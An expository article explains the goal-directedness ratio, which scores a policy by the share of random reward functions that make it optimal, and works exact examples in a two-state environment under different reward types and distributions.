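# Scoring goal-directedness by the fraction of reward functions that make a policy optimal

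## What the score measures and where it came from

The goal-directedness ratio measures how much a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. To compute it, an analyst writes the behaviour as a rule, draws many possible goals at random, and finds the share of them for which that rule is the best one to follow. The analyst then divides this share by the chance of getting the same rule by choosing every action at random. A rule that is best for many goals scores well above one, and a rule that is best for hardly any scores close to zero.

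Xu and Rivera (2024) proposed the ratio as a tool for AI safety in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They worry that an advanced AI system might pursue a goal nobody intended, which it can do only if it pursues goals at all. Rigorous definitions of goal-directedness already existed, but Xu and Rivera found them hard to compute in realistic settings. Their own definition uses older, fairly simple mathematics from the theory of sequential decisions.

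### Environments, policies and rewards

That theory deals with anything that acts in a sequence of steps. The environment consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Adding rewards gives a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The score starts from the environment without rewards.

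A policy is a rule that gives one action for each state. It has no memory, so it gives the same action every time the agent returns to a state. The number of policies grows quickly with the number of states. Ten states with four actions each allow 4^10, or 1,048,576, policies. Xu and Rivera used environments of this size in their basic experiments.

A reward function represents a goal by assigning numbers to states (state rewards) or to moves between states (transition rewards). For example, the goal "be in the warm room" becomes a reward of 1 in the warm room and 0 everywhere else.

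Rewards arrive over time, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the later ones count. A reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps off is worth about 0.35 now, and a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The total is the policy's return:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

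Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The return depends on both the policy and the starting state. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible return from every starting state. Every reward function on a finite environment has at least one optimal policy, and some have several.

### Why "optimal for something" is too weak

Under these definitions, every policy is optimal for some reward function, so we can't use this property to identify goal-directed policies.

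The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to inferring rewards from behaviour, points out that if the reward is zero everywhere, all policies are optimal, because they all get the same return. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) makes the same point with a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route gets the mouse any cheese, so all routes are equally good, and aimless wandering looks the same as a determined search.

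Excluding flat reward functions does not help much, because a reward function over transitions can be constructed to fit any policy. For example, in an environment where each action leads with certainty to a different next state, the reward can be 1 for each transition the policy makes and 0 for all others. The policy then receives the maximum reward at every step, and any policy that departs from it receives less. The same construction works for a policy generated by coin flips.

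The problem also arises in arguments about rational preference. Katja Grace explains in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, since the agent could rate that exact history above all others. She draws on an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who applies it to an agent that just twitches on the ground. The twitching is consistent with maximising a utility function, but nobody would say the agent has a goal in any interesting sense.

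Ng and Russell (2000) wanted to recover the reward function behind observed optimal behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal and found that it is typically large, a difficulty they called degeneracy. To choose a single reward function from the set, they added rules of thumb that favour the one that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

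The score measures the size of that same set of reward functions. Every policy is optimal for some reward functions, but the number varies from very many to almost none. The analyst fixes a probability distribution over reward functions and calculates how likely a random draw is to make the policy optimal. The all-zero function is then no longer a problem, because a draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being exactly zero everywhere. A reward function built to fit one policy still counts, but only by as much probability as the distribution gives to it and its close neighbours.

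Xu and Rivera connect a large share to goal-directedness through the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, roughly the view that a system has goals to the extent that describing it as having goals works well. They add that a goal-directed policy should do well on many reward functions, since this suggests that it can generalize to new states and tasks. The second step is more debatable, because a policy that is perfect for one peculiar goal and useless for all others is fully goal-directed in the everyday sense but may still get a small share.

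### Two states, four policies

The smallest useful example has two states, A and B. In each state, the system can stay or move to the other, so there are four policies. One goes to A and stays there, one goes to B and stays there, one stays wherever it starts, and one alternates between A and B forever.

States A and B each get a reward, drawn independently from the same continuous range. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The system collects the reward of the state it is in, then acts.

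| Policy | Action in A | Action in B | Return from A | Return from B | Share of all reward functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | stay | move | 6.0 | 5.6 | 1/2 |
| Settle in B | move | stay | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1/2 |
| Always stay | stay | stay | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Always move | move | move | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0 |

Settling in A gives the highest return from both starting points. In general, the best policy goes to whichever state has the higher reward and stays there. By symmetry, A has the higher reward in half of all draws and B in the other half, so each settling policy is optimal for half of the reward functions. This holds for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

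The other two policies are optimal only if A and B have exactly the same reward, which has probability zero. "Always stay" fails because it stays forever in the lower-reward state when a single move would reach the better one. "Always move" fails from both states. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, uses this environment to illustrate what he calls a dominated option. Starting in A, the return from alternating is (r_A + γr_B)/(1 − γ²), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. This is a weighted average of the return from staying in A, with weight γ/(1 + γ), and the return from moving to B and staying there, with weight 1/(1 + γ). A weighted average never exceeds the larger of the two returns, so no state rewards make alternating strictly best. Turner compares this to choosing between chocolate and bananas: if somebody values one more than the other, taking half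 of each is never the best choice.

The two zero scores fit the common-sense idea of pursuing a goal. A system that leaves A for B and then leaves B for A is like the shopper in Grace's example, who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. The shopper pays a little for each swap and ends up with the original fruit and less money. "Always stay" contains a similar conflict, since the system acts as if A is worth keeping when in A and B is worth keeping when in B.

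The scores of 1/2 and 0 depend on requiring a policy to be optimal from every starting state. Starting from A, "always stay" and "settle in A" produce the same behaviour, and both are optimal whenever A gives more reward. Turner works from one starting state at a time and assigns the share of reward functions to the path the system follows, described by how often it visits each state. From A there are three such paths, with shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Xu and Rivera score the whole policy, including its action in every state, which distinguishes "always stay" from "settle in A".

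### From Turner's measure to the ratio

In 2019 Turner was studying environments, not judging a particular agent. He wanted to know whether some actions are good for a wide range of goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. His example is travelling as fast as possible to a random point on Earth: for most destinations, the journey begins with a drive to the nearest airport. To formalize this, he drew each state's reward independently from one bounded, continuous distribution and measured the share of reward functions for which each path is optimal. He called this share the path's optimality measure. In later versions, he and Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli call it optimality probability.

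Turner used the measure to argue that optimal behaviour tends to seek power, which he defined as the ability to achieve goals in general. The tendency has exceptions. In one of his own examples, a small environment, the action most likely to be optimal leads away from the state with the most power.

In a 2024 forum post, Dylan Xu, Richard Ngo and Martín Soto took a policy as given and asked whether being optimal for a large share of reward functions is a sign that it pursues something. They called their score "coherence". Xu and Rivera's paper, from October 2024, used the same ratio but called it "goal-directedness", and they presented the paper as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on safe and trustworthy agents. A footnote in the paper distinguishes goal-directedness from coherence and agency. It describes coherence, roughly, as an agent's ability not to contradict itself in pursuit of a goal,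 and agency as a broader term with connotations from psychology and economics.

The ratio is closely related to a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg to compute the probability that a system is better described as an "agent", acting on some utility function, than as a "device", acting on some fixed rule. Xu and Rivera set out the correspondence between the two methods and concede that the earlier treatment of devices seems more elegant than their own uniform baseline. Other measures start from a known task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, scores an agent's performance on a task relative to that of a uniformly random policy and the best its capabilities allow. Xu and Rivera's ratio needs no task, which is its main advantage when the goal is unknown.

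The ratio compares two ways of producing a policy at random.

Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks an action uniformly at random in each state, independently of the other states and without reference to any goal. All policies are then equally likely, so each has probability 1/4 in the two-state example.

Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws each reward independently and uniformly from the same range, which Xu and Rivera set at −1 to 1, and then picks a policy that is optimal for those rewards. A policy's probability under URS equals its optimality probability, apart from the effect of reward functions that have several optimal policies, since URS picks only one of them.

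The goal-directedness ratio G is a policy's probability under URS divided by its probability under UPS. UPS gives all policies the same probability, so G equals the URS probability multiplied by the number of policies. G = 1 means that the policy is equally likely under URS and UPS. In the two-state example, each settling policy has G = (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, and "always stay" and "always move" have G = 0.

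### What a user has to decide

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because any such measure only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. That description fits G, whether or not the general claim holds. The same policy can score high or low depending on how the analyst sets up the calculation. After fixing the environment and the discount factor, the analyst still has five decisions to make, which are best made in the following order because each depends on the earlier ones.

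1. The kind of reward. Turner puts rewards on states, while Xu and Rivera's formal definition puts them on transitions. The two-state example shows how much hangs on this: with transition rewards all four policies get a share above zero, including "always move".

2. The distribution of rewards. Under URS the width of the range is harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the optimal policies as they were. The shape of the distribution is another matter, and so is the decision whether to reward every state or transition or only a few of them.

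3. The baseline. UPS is the usual choice, but Xu and Rivera also divide one reward-based probability by another. That tests whether a policy suits sparse goals in particular, so figures with different baselines are not comparable.

4. The tolerance, or how far below the best possible return a policy may fall and still count. Exact optimality is a harsh standard, and Xu and Rivera point out that no real agent meets it for any reward function worth considering. In the two-state example "always stay" loses very little when A and B pay almost the same, so even a small tolerance lifts its share above zero.

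5. The estimator. Two states need only pencil and paper. For ten states with four actions, a sample of 10,000 reward functions with one optimal policy taken for each can reach at most about one policy in a hundred, and the count for any particular policy will nearly always be zero. Xu and Rivera therefore train a classifier to guess whether a policy came from URS or UPS, and convert its guess into G.

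## Computing the fraction exactly in a small environment

A policy's return weights each reward by how often the policy collects it. The visit distribution gives these weights. For a given policy and starting state, it lists the number of visits to every state, discounting later visits in the same way as later rewards. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, "settle in A" starting from A makes 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to A and none to B. Starting from B, it makes one visit to B and nine discounted visits to A. "Always move" starting from A makes 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B.

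The return is each state's visits times its reward, summed over the states. With rewards of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, starting in B, then moving to A and staying there returns 9 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 5.6. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that the visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so policies differ only in how they spread that total over the states.

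The visit distribution depends on the environment and the policy, but not on the reward function. An analyst can therefore compute it once and then determine which reward functions make the policy optimal.

### The cone of rewards that favour a policy

One policy does at least as well as another when the first's visit distribution minus the second's, multiplied by the rewards and summed, is zero or more. This inequality is linear in the rewards, so it divides the space of all reward functions in two along a flat surface through the origin. A policy is optimal for the reward functions that satisfy the inequality against every other policy.

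In an environment with ten states and four actions, comparing a policy with every other deterministic policy would take over a million inequalities, but most of them are redundant. A policy is optimal exactly when, for each state and each alternative action, taking that action once and then following the policy does not raise the return. Ten states with three alternative actions each give 30 inequalities.

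Ng and Russell put these inequalities into one formula in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Label the actions so that the policy takes action 1 in every state, which is always possible because the labels are arbitrary. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities that action 1 leads from each state (row) to each next state (column), and let P_a be the same table for another action a. R is the column of state rewards and I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a other than 1,

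(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

where the inequality must hold in every row. The middle factor equals I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, and its rows are the policy's visit distributions from each starting state. Multiplying it by R gives the return from every state. The first factor then compares the average return from wherever action 1 leads with the average return from wherever action a leads.

The derivation in Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the current reward cancels when rewards depend only on the state. The policy's action has to maximise the present state's reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state. The present state's reward is the same for every action, so only the expected returns from the next states affect which action is optimal.

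In the two-state example, the visit distributions for "settle in A" are (10, 0) from A and (9, 1) from B. The policy's action always leads to A and the alternative always leads to B, so both rows give the same condition: (10 − 9)r_A + (0 − 1)r_B ≥ 0, or r_A ≥ r_B. For "always stay", the visit distributions are (10, 0) and (0, 10). The row for A gives r_A ≥ r_B and the row for B gives r_B ≥ r_A, so both hold only when the rewards are equal. "Always move" gives the same two conditions.

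The set of reward functions that satisfy such inequalities is a cone. If two reward functions are in the set, so is their sum, and so is either one with all its rewards doubled. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the same set as a normal cone, the set of directions in which a given corner or face of a solid is furthest out. The paper also explains that adding a constant to every reward does not change which policies are optimal, because all policies have the same total number of visits.

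The fraction is the probability that a random reward function falls inside the policy's cone. With two state rewards, r_A on the horizontal axis and r_B on the vertical axis, the diagonal r_A = r_B splits the plane into two halves. The half below the diagonal is the cone for settling in A, and the half above it is the cone for settling in B. The cones for "always stay" and "always move" are the diagonal itself, which has no area.

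### Why the fractions add up to one

Every reward function has at least one optimal policy, so the cones together cover the whole space of reward functions. They overlap only where two policies tie, and policies with different visit distributions tie only if the rewards satisfy an exact equation. Turner and colleagues prove that this has probability zero when the rewards come from a continuous distribution. Ties aside, the fractions of all policies therefore add up to 1.

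The sum rule is a good check on any calculation of the fractions. It also means the average fraction is one divided by the number of policies, which is just under one in a million for 4^10 policies.

The rule fails if two actions do the same thing. Suppose state A had two "stay" buttons and rewards depended only on the state. Every policy that stays in A would have a twin that presses the other button, and the two would tie for every reward function, so adding up their optimality probabilities would count the same cone twice. An analyst can avoid this by merging duplicate actions first, or by splitting each tie among the tied policies, as uniform reward sampling does when it picks an optimal policy at random.

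### Dominated visit distributions

Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution from a given state non-dominated if, for some reward function and some discount factor, it gives a strictly higher return than every other visit distribution available from that state. The rest are dominated. The alternating path is dominated because its return is a weighted average of the returns of two other paths. Its visits from A, (5.26, 4.74), likewise lie on the straight line between (10, 0), for staying in A, and (1, 9), for going to B and staying there.

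Dropping the dominated distributions shortens the exact calculation, since every reward function has at least one non-dominated distribution among its best. Every non-dominated distribution has a positive share as long as the rewards can take any combination of values within some range. The proof starts from a reward function that makes the distribution strictly best, then rescales and shifts the rewards to fit the range, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The distribution also stays best under slightly different rewards, so a whole neighbourhood of reward functions counts towards its share.

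A policy can have a fraction of zero even if none of its visit distributions is dominated. For example, each of the two paths of "always stay" is strictly best for some state rewards, but no reward function makes both strictly best. "Always move" also has a fraction of zero, in its case because its path is dominated from both starting points.

Symmetry sometimes gives the fraction without any geometry. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment with three outcomes that an agent can maintain forever. One action leaves all three available, and the other leaves only two of them. If the rewards are independent draws from the same uniform distribution, each outcome is best in a third of cases. As γ approaches 1, the first action is optimal only when the outcome exclusive to it is best, because it takes longer than the second action to reach the other two. Its optimality probability is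 therefore 1/3, and the second action's is 2/3. They also published code that calculates optimality probabilities for small deterministic environments with uniform rewards.

### The two states with rewards on the moves

With transition rewards, the two-state example has four rewards instead of two: a for staying in A, b for staying in B, x for moving from A to B, and y for moving from B to A. Each is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Normal rewards make an exact answer easy to write down.

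Consider "always stay". From A, it collects a forever, which is worth a/(1 − γ). Moving once to B and then staying there is worth x + γb/(1 − γ). Staying in A is at least as good when

a ≥ (1 − γ)x + γb

and the same reasoning in B gives b ≥ (1 − γ)y + γa. For "always move", the return from A is (x + γy)/(1 − γ²), and a single pause in A must not improve it. This gives x + γy ≥ (1 + γ)a, and the mirror condition in B is y + γx ≥ (1 + γ)b. "Settle in A" needs (1 + γ)a ≥ x + γy, so that leaving A does not pay, and (1 − γ)y + γa ≥ b, so that staying in B does not pay either.

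Each policy has two conditions. Write each condition as a quantity that must be zero or more, and both quantities are weighted sums of normal draws, so they are jointly normal with mean zero. The probability that both are positive is

fraction = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π

where ρ is their correlation and the arcsine is in radians. With no correlation the fraction is 1/4, the chance of two heads in two coin flips. It rises to 1/2 when the conditions always hold together and falls to 0 when each rules out the other.

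For "always stay" with γ = 0.9, the two quantities are a − 0.9b − 0.1x and b − 0.9a − 0.1y. The variance of each is the sum of its squared weights, 1 + 0.81 + 0.01 = 1.82. The covariance is found by multiplying the two weights on each shared reward and adding the results, which gives −0.9 for a and −0.9 for b, or −1.8 in total. The correlation is −1.8/1.82 = −0.989, and the formula gives a fraction of 0.024.

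| Policy | Condition in A | Condition in B | Correlation ρ | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | a ≥ 0.1x + 0.9b | b ≥ 0.1y + 0.9a | −0.989 | 2.4% |
| Always move | x + 0.9y ≥ 1.9a | y + 0.9x ≥ 1.9b | 0.332 | 30.4% |
| Settle in A | 1.9a ≥ x + 0.9y | 0.1y + 0.9a ≥ b | 0.516 | 33.6% |
| Settle in B | 0.1x + 0.9b ≥ a | 1.9b ≥ y + 0.9x | 0.516 | 33.6% |

The fractions add up to 1, as they should. "Always move" and "settle in A" differ only in what they do in A, so the table gives them opposite conditions in A, and their cones share the wall between those conditions. Each cone borders the next in the order "always stay", "settle in A", "always move", "settle in B", and the last borders the first.

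This ring is flat, although the four rewards make a four-dimensional space, because two kinds of change to the rewards don't affect which policy is best. One is adding the same number to all four. The other is adding 1 for each step that begins in A and subtracting 0.9 for each step that ends there. An agent that enters A loses 0.9 and gains 1 a step later, which is worth 0.9 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. With these two directions removed, the cones are slices of a circle. "Always stay" takes 8.5 degrees, "always move" 109.4 degrees, and the settling policies 121 degrees each.

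"Always stay" is optimal for only a small fraction of reward functions because it needs two almost equally good states and low rewards for moving between them. For example, take a = 1, b = 1.05, x = −1 and y = 0. B is slightly better than A, but an agent in A still does better by staying, which returns 10, than by moving to B, which returns −1 + 0.9 × 10.5 = 8.45. An agent in B also does better by staying.

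### How the discount factor changes the fractions

The same formula works at any discount factor γ. The three correlations are −γ/(1 − γ + γ²) for "always stay", γ/(1 + γ + γ²) for "always move", and γ²/√(1 + γ² + γ⁴) for either settling policy.

| Policy | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 25% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Always move | 25% | 29.6% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
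| Settle in A | 25% | 28.5% | 33.6% | 34.7% |
| Settle in B | 25% | 28.5% | 33.6% | 34.7% |

At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The optimal choice in A depends on whether a is greater than x, the optimal choice in B depends on whether b is greater than y, and the two comparisons are independent. Each of the four policies is therefore optimal with probability 1/4, the same as its probability under uniform policy sampling, so G is 1 for all of them. Scores can differ between policies in this environment only because a choice in one state affects what the agent can collect later.

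As γ approaches 1, the optimal policy maximizes the long-run average reward per step. Staying in A forever averages a, staying in B forever averages b, and alternating averages (x + y)/2. The agent can reach all three loops from either state, so the optimal policy should end up in the same loop wherever it starts. "Always stay" ends up in different loops from different starting states, so its fraction goes to zero. The alternating loop is best a little less often than either of the other two because an average of two draws is less likely to be extreme than a single draw.

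The formula is this simple because each policy here has only two conditions. Three jointly normal conditions have a similar formula, but there is no general one for four or more. Larger environments therefore call for sampling or other estimates. With ten states and four actions, for example, each policy has 30 conditions.

### State rewards against transition rewards

"Always move" gets a fraction of 0 with state rewards and 30.4% with transition rewards, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. The goal-directedness ratio divides this fraction by 1/4, which gives G = 0 with state rewards and G = 1.22 with transition rewards. "Settle in A" falls from G = 2 with state rewards to G = 1.35 with transition rewards, so the gap between the two policies nearly disappears.

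Both answers are reasonable. State rewards can only express preferences about where to be, and a system that always switches between the two states has no consistent preference of that kind. Transition rewards can also express preferences about what to do. For example, a delivery driver who earns money for each trip between two depots has good reason to keep driving back and forth. If x = 1.2, y = 0.3, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the trips pay more than waiting at either depot, so "always move" is optimal.

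Geometry explains why every deterministic policy is optimal for some transition rewards. A policy's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, not just how often it visits each state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that the occupancy measures of all policies, including random ones, form the convex hull of the deterministic ones, which is the smallest solid without dents that contains all their points. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the deterministic policies are exactly the corners of this solid. Each corner is the single furthest point in some direction, and a direction here is a reward for each action in each state. So every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some such rewards, and for all rewards close enough to them.

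The two-state example starts in A or B with equal probability, and γ = 0.9. The expected discounted counts, in the order stay in A, stay in B, A to B, B to A, are (5, 5, 0, 0) for "always stay", (0, 0, 5, 5) for "always move", (9.5, 0, 0, 0.5) for "settle in A" and (0, 9.5, 0.5, 0) for "settle in B". These are four separate corners of the set of achievable counts. With state rewards, the return depends only on the number of steps that begin in each state. Those counts are (9.5, 0.5) for "settle in A" and (0.5, 9.5) for "settle in B", while "always stay" and "always move" both have (5, 5), the midpoint between the settling policies. Under any state reward, at least one settling policy therefore has a return at least as high as "always stay" and "always move".

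Anyone who reports a score should therefore say whether it uses state or transition rewards. State rewards fit better if the question is whether a system is trying to bring about some state of affairs, because a mere habit of moving doesn't raise the score. Transition rewards fit better when the goal might reasonably concern the action itself. Many more behaviours can be optimal under transition rewards, so a middling score is weaker evidence of a goal about the state of the world.

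### Paying only for the final state

A stricter option is to give no reward until the end. John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, suggested this as a check for long-term goals in the comments on *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), the forum post that introduced the ratio. If an agent cares only about the far future, the value of a state should equal the best expected value it can reach in the next step, with no reward along the way. Ngo replied that some set of values fits any policy. Wentworth answered that this is true only if the equation includes a reward at every step. Without those rewards, a policy that moves from A to B when it could stay implies that B is worth more than A, and one that also moves from B to A implies the opposite. Such a policy is consistent only if A and B have equal value.

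Ngo accepted the point and proposed drawing a boundary around a part of the environment where only the exits give reward. The analyst can then check whether the policy takes the shortest path to whichever exit it chooses. For every pair of exits, there should also be some number k such that the policy always goes to the better one unless the other is at least k steps closer. Finally, these pairwise preferences should fit into a single ranking. The number k comes from discounting. With γ = 0.9 and exits that give rewards of 2 and 1, k is 7, because 2 × 0.9⁶ = 1.06 but 2 × 0.9⁷ = 0.96. Ngo expected a practical measure to allow a few contradictions.

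*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth, 2024) develops the argument in an environment with no randomness, where the agent acts for a fixed number of steps and only the final state has a value. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in that case.

The proof relies on conflicting choices. Suppose two states can both lead to X or Y in the next step, and the policy picks X from one and Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, X and Y must be equally good, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. Each conflict therefore adds an equation between final states. If the equations link all the final states, all their values must be equal, and the policy fails the test. Otherwise, the final states fall into groups that the analyst can rank by the policy's choices, and giving each group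 its rank as a value makes the policy optimal. "Always stay" fails wherever every state can reach every other in one step, because from each state it chooses that state over all the others.

Wentworth notes that every policy passes the test if the analyst may also choose rewards for earlier steps, because large enough rewards for whatever the policy does will make it optimal. He compares this to an electric field, which can take any form if charges can be placed anywhere, but only certain forms in empty space. His point holds for rewards attached to moves, but rewards attached to states are more restrictive, even when given at every step. In the two-state example, they rule out "always stay" and "always move".

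A test based on final-state values is strict about conflicts but allows delay. In the two-state example with ten steps, a policy can move between A and B for nine steps and still be optimal if its last step leads to the better state from either state. Ngo's shortest-path condition would rule out this delay because it uses a discount. The theorem gives a yes-or-no result, while the fraction measures degree. The theorem's proof also assumes that the agent knows which state it is in.

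Every policy passes the test in an environment where no two routes lead to the same state. If each final state's value is minus the number of moves on the way there that the policy would not have made, then from any point the policy's own route leads to the best final state still available. Text generation has this structure if the state is all the text so far and each action adds one word, so any language model passes, however aimless its output.

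If every state has the same number of continuations and the final rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every policy is equally likely to be optimal, because swapping branches turns any policy into any other without changing the distribution of rewards. All policies therefore have the same fraction, and G is exactly 1 for each.

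## Choosing the distribution of reward functions

Drawing rewards from a normal distribution gave an exact formula in the two-state example, but other distributions are just as defensible, and some rank the four policies differently. In the table, only the distribution of the four transition rewards changes, while the environment and γ = 0.9 stay the same.

| Distribution of rewards | Always stay | Always move | Settle in A | Settle in B |
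|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1 (URS) | 2.9% | 29.2% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| Normal | 2.4% | 30.4% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Cauchy | 3.8% | 33.3% | 31.4% | 31.4% |
| Sparse (USS) | 5.8% | 32.4% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| One nonzero reward, random sign | 12.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

The Cauchy distribution has a central peak like the normal one, but its tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance. Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) gives rewards to some transitions and zero to the rest. In the last row, the extreme case, only one transition has a reward or a penalty.

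The uniform row needs only ordinary integration. As before, a and b are the rewards for staying in A and B, x is the reward for moving from A to B, and y is the reward for moving back. "Always move" is optimal when a is at most p = (x + 0.9y)/1.9 and b is at most q = (y + 0.9x)/1.9. For given x and y this has probability (1 + p)(1 + q)/4, and averaging over x and y gives (1 + 0.166)/4, or 29.2%. For Cauchy rewards, an integral takes the place of the arcsine formula:

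fraction = 1/4 + (1/2π²) ∫₀^∞ ln[h(t)/h(−t)] dt/t, with h(t) = Σ |uᵢ + t·vᵢ|

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights on reward i in the policy's two conditions.

The settling policies score highest under uniform and normal rewards, where "always move" comes third, but "always move" comes first under the other three distributions. Its goal-directedness ratio G rises from 1.17 with uniform rewards to 1.50 with a single nonzero reward, while G for each settling policy falls from 1.36 to 1.00. "Always stay" comes last under all five distributions, although the fraction of reward functions that make it optimal varies by a factor of five.

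### Independent rewards from one distribution

Someone who knows only the range of the rewards can draw each one independently and uniformly from that range. This is the maximum-entropy choice, which assumes as little as possible beyond the range. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) justify independent draws by maximum entropy and recommend the uniform distribution to anyone with no prior opinion about the rewards.

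They suggest a normal or Laplace distribution for problems in which most states have negligible rewards. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) similarly recommends a uniform distribution if only the range of rewards is known, and a normal or Laplace distribution if the rewards should be close to particular values. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) adds that normal rewards are a simple way to represent uncertainty around a best guess and keep the mathematics manageable.

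These reasons come from the task of inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, and some of them do not carry over to scoring. The scale of the rewards has no effect on the fractions, so choosing a narrow normal distribution because most rewards should be negligible gives the same fractions as choosing a wide one. Only the shape of the distribution matters, in particular how much larger the biggest rewards are than the rest.

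A poor choice of distribution also matters more in scoring than in inferring rewards from behaviour. When Ramachandran and Amir tested their inference method, they drew the true rewards from normal distributions but started the inference from a uniform one. It still recovered the rewards better than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, because the observed behaviour helped correct the starting assumption. Scoring has no such correction, because the fraction is the probability that the chosen distribution assigns to the policy's cone.

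For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, Ramachandran and Amir propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. But the density they give is symmetric, so high rewards are as likely as low ones. An analyst who wants only a few goal states needs an asymmetric version.

The rewards of different states need not be independent either. In adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir expect similar states to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has taken the treasure, two states that differ only in whether a door is locked should have similar rewards. They encode this with an Ising prior, a formula from the physics of magnets that correlates the rewards of neighbouring states.

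Correlations between rewards can change the scores a lot. Suppose the rewards for staying in A and staying in B are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, while the rewards for moving remain independent. The fraction of reward functions that make "always stay" optimal rises from 2.4% to 8.7%. If the two rewards for staying are always equal, the fraction reaches one third, because "always stay" is then optimal whenever that shared reward exceeds both rewards for moving.

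### Sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera introduced the USS measure to favour simple goals over convoluted ones. They define it as follows for an environment with N transitions.

1. Draw a whole number k from 1 to N, with every value equally likely.
2. Choose k different transitions at random.
3. Draw a reward between −1 and 1 for each of them, and give the others zero.
4. Pick a policy that is optimal for the result.

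They expect policies that often come out of this procedure to be far-sighted, because a sparse reward may be many steps away and an optimal policy has to consider distant consequences. However, the rewards are less sparse than the procedure's name suggests, since on average about half of the transitions have one. With 40 transitions, only one draw in ten has four or fewer rewarded transitions.

The two-state example has four transitions, so k runs from 1 to 4.

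| Number of nonzero rewards | Always stay | Always move | Each settling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 5.5% | 32.9% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| 4 (same as URS) | 2.9% | 29.2% | 34.0% |
| Average (USS) | 5.8% | 32.4% | 30.9% |

"Always move" scores highest when there are one or two nonzero rewards, and the settling policies score highest when there are three or four. USS averages the four cases and puts "always move" slightly ahead. An analyst who gave more weight to the cases with more nonzero rewards would get the opposite order, and no principle determines how to weight them. In a later experiment, Xu and Rivera used a fixed proportion, giving rewards to 1% of the 500 states in Taxi, a simulated game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger.

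The range of the rewards also starts to matter. Adding a constant to every reward is harmless, but changing the range from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] shifts only the nonzero rewards and leaves the zeros unchanged. If the one nonzero reward is always positive, "always move" gets 1/2, each settling policy gets 1/4 and "always stay" gets 0. If it is always negative, all four policies get 1/4, so G is 1 for each of them.

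Xu and Rivera's other ratio, the probability under USS divided by the probability under URS, is 2.0 for "always stay", 1.1 for "always move" and 0.9 for the settling policies. "Always stay" therefore has the highest ratio, although it has the lowest score under both distributions. Its ratio is high because a sparse draw quite often penalises moving while leaving both kinds of staying at zero.

### Does sparse mean simple?

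Xu and Rivera argue that it takes less effort to specify rewards for a few transitions than for all of them. A rough count of bits supports this. If each reward takes 8 bits, a separate reward for each of 40 transitions takes 320 bits. If only four rewards are nonzero, 49 bits are enough, with 17 to identify the transitions and 32 to give their values.

The idea has a precedent in inverse reinforcement learning. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell penalised the total size of the rewards, which favours reward functions that are nonzero in only a few states. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a fully known optimal policy, this method finds the most probable reward function under a Laplace distribution. That reward function can contain many zeros, but a random draw from the Laplace distribution almost surely contains none. An analyst who wants sparse draws therefore has to put the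 zeros in explicitly, as USS does.

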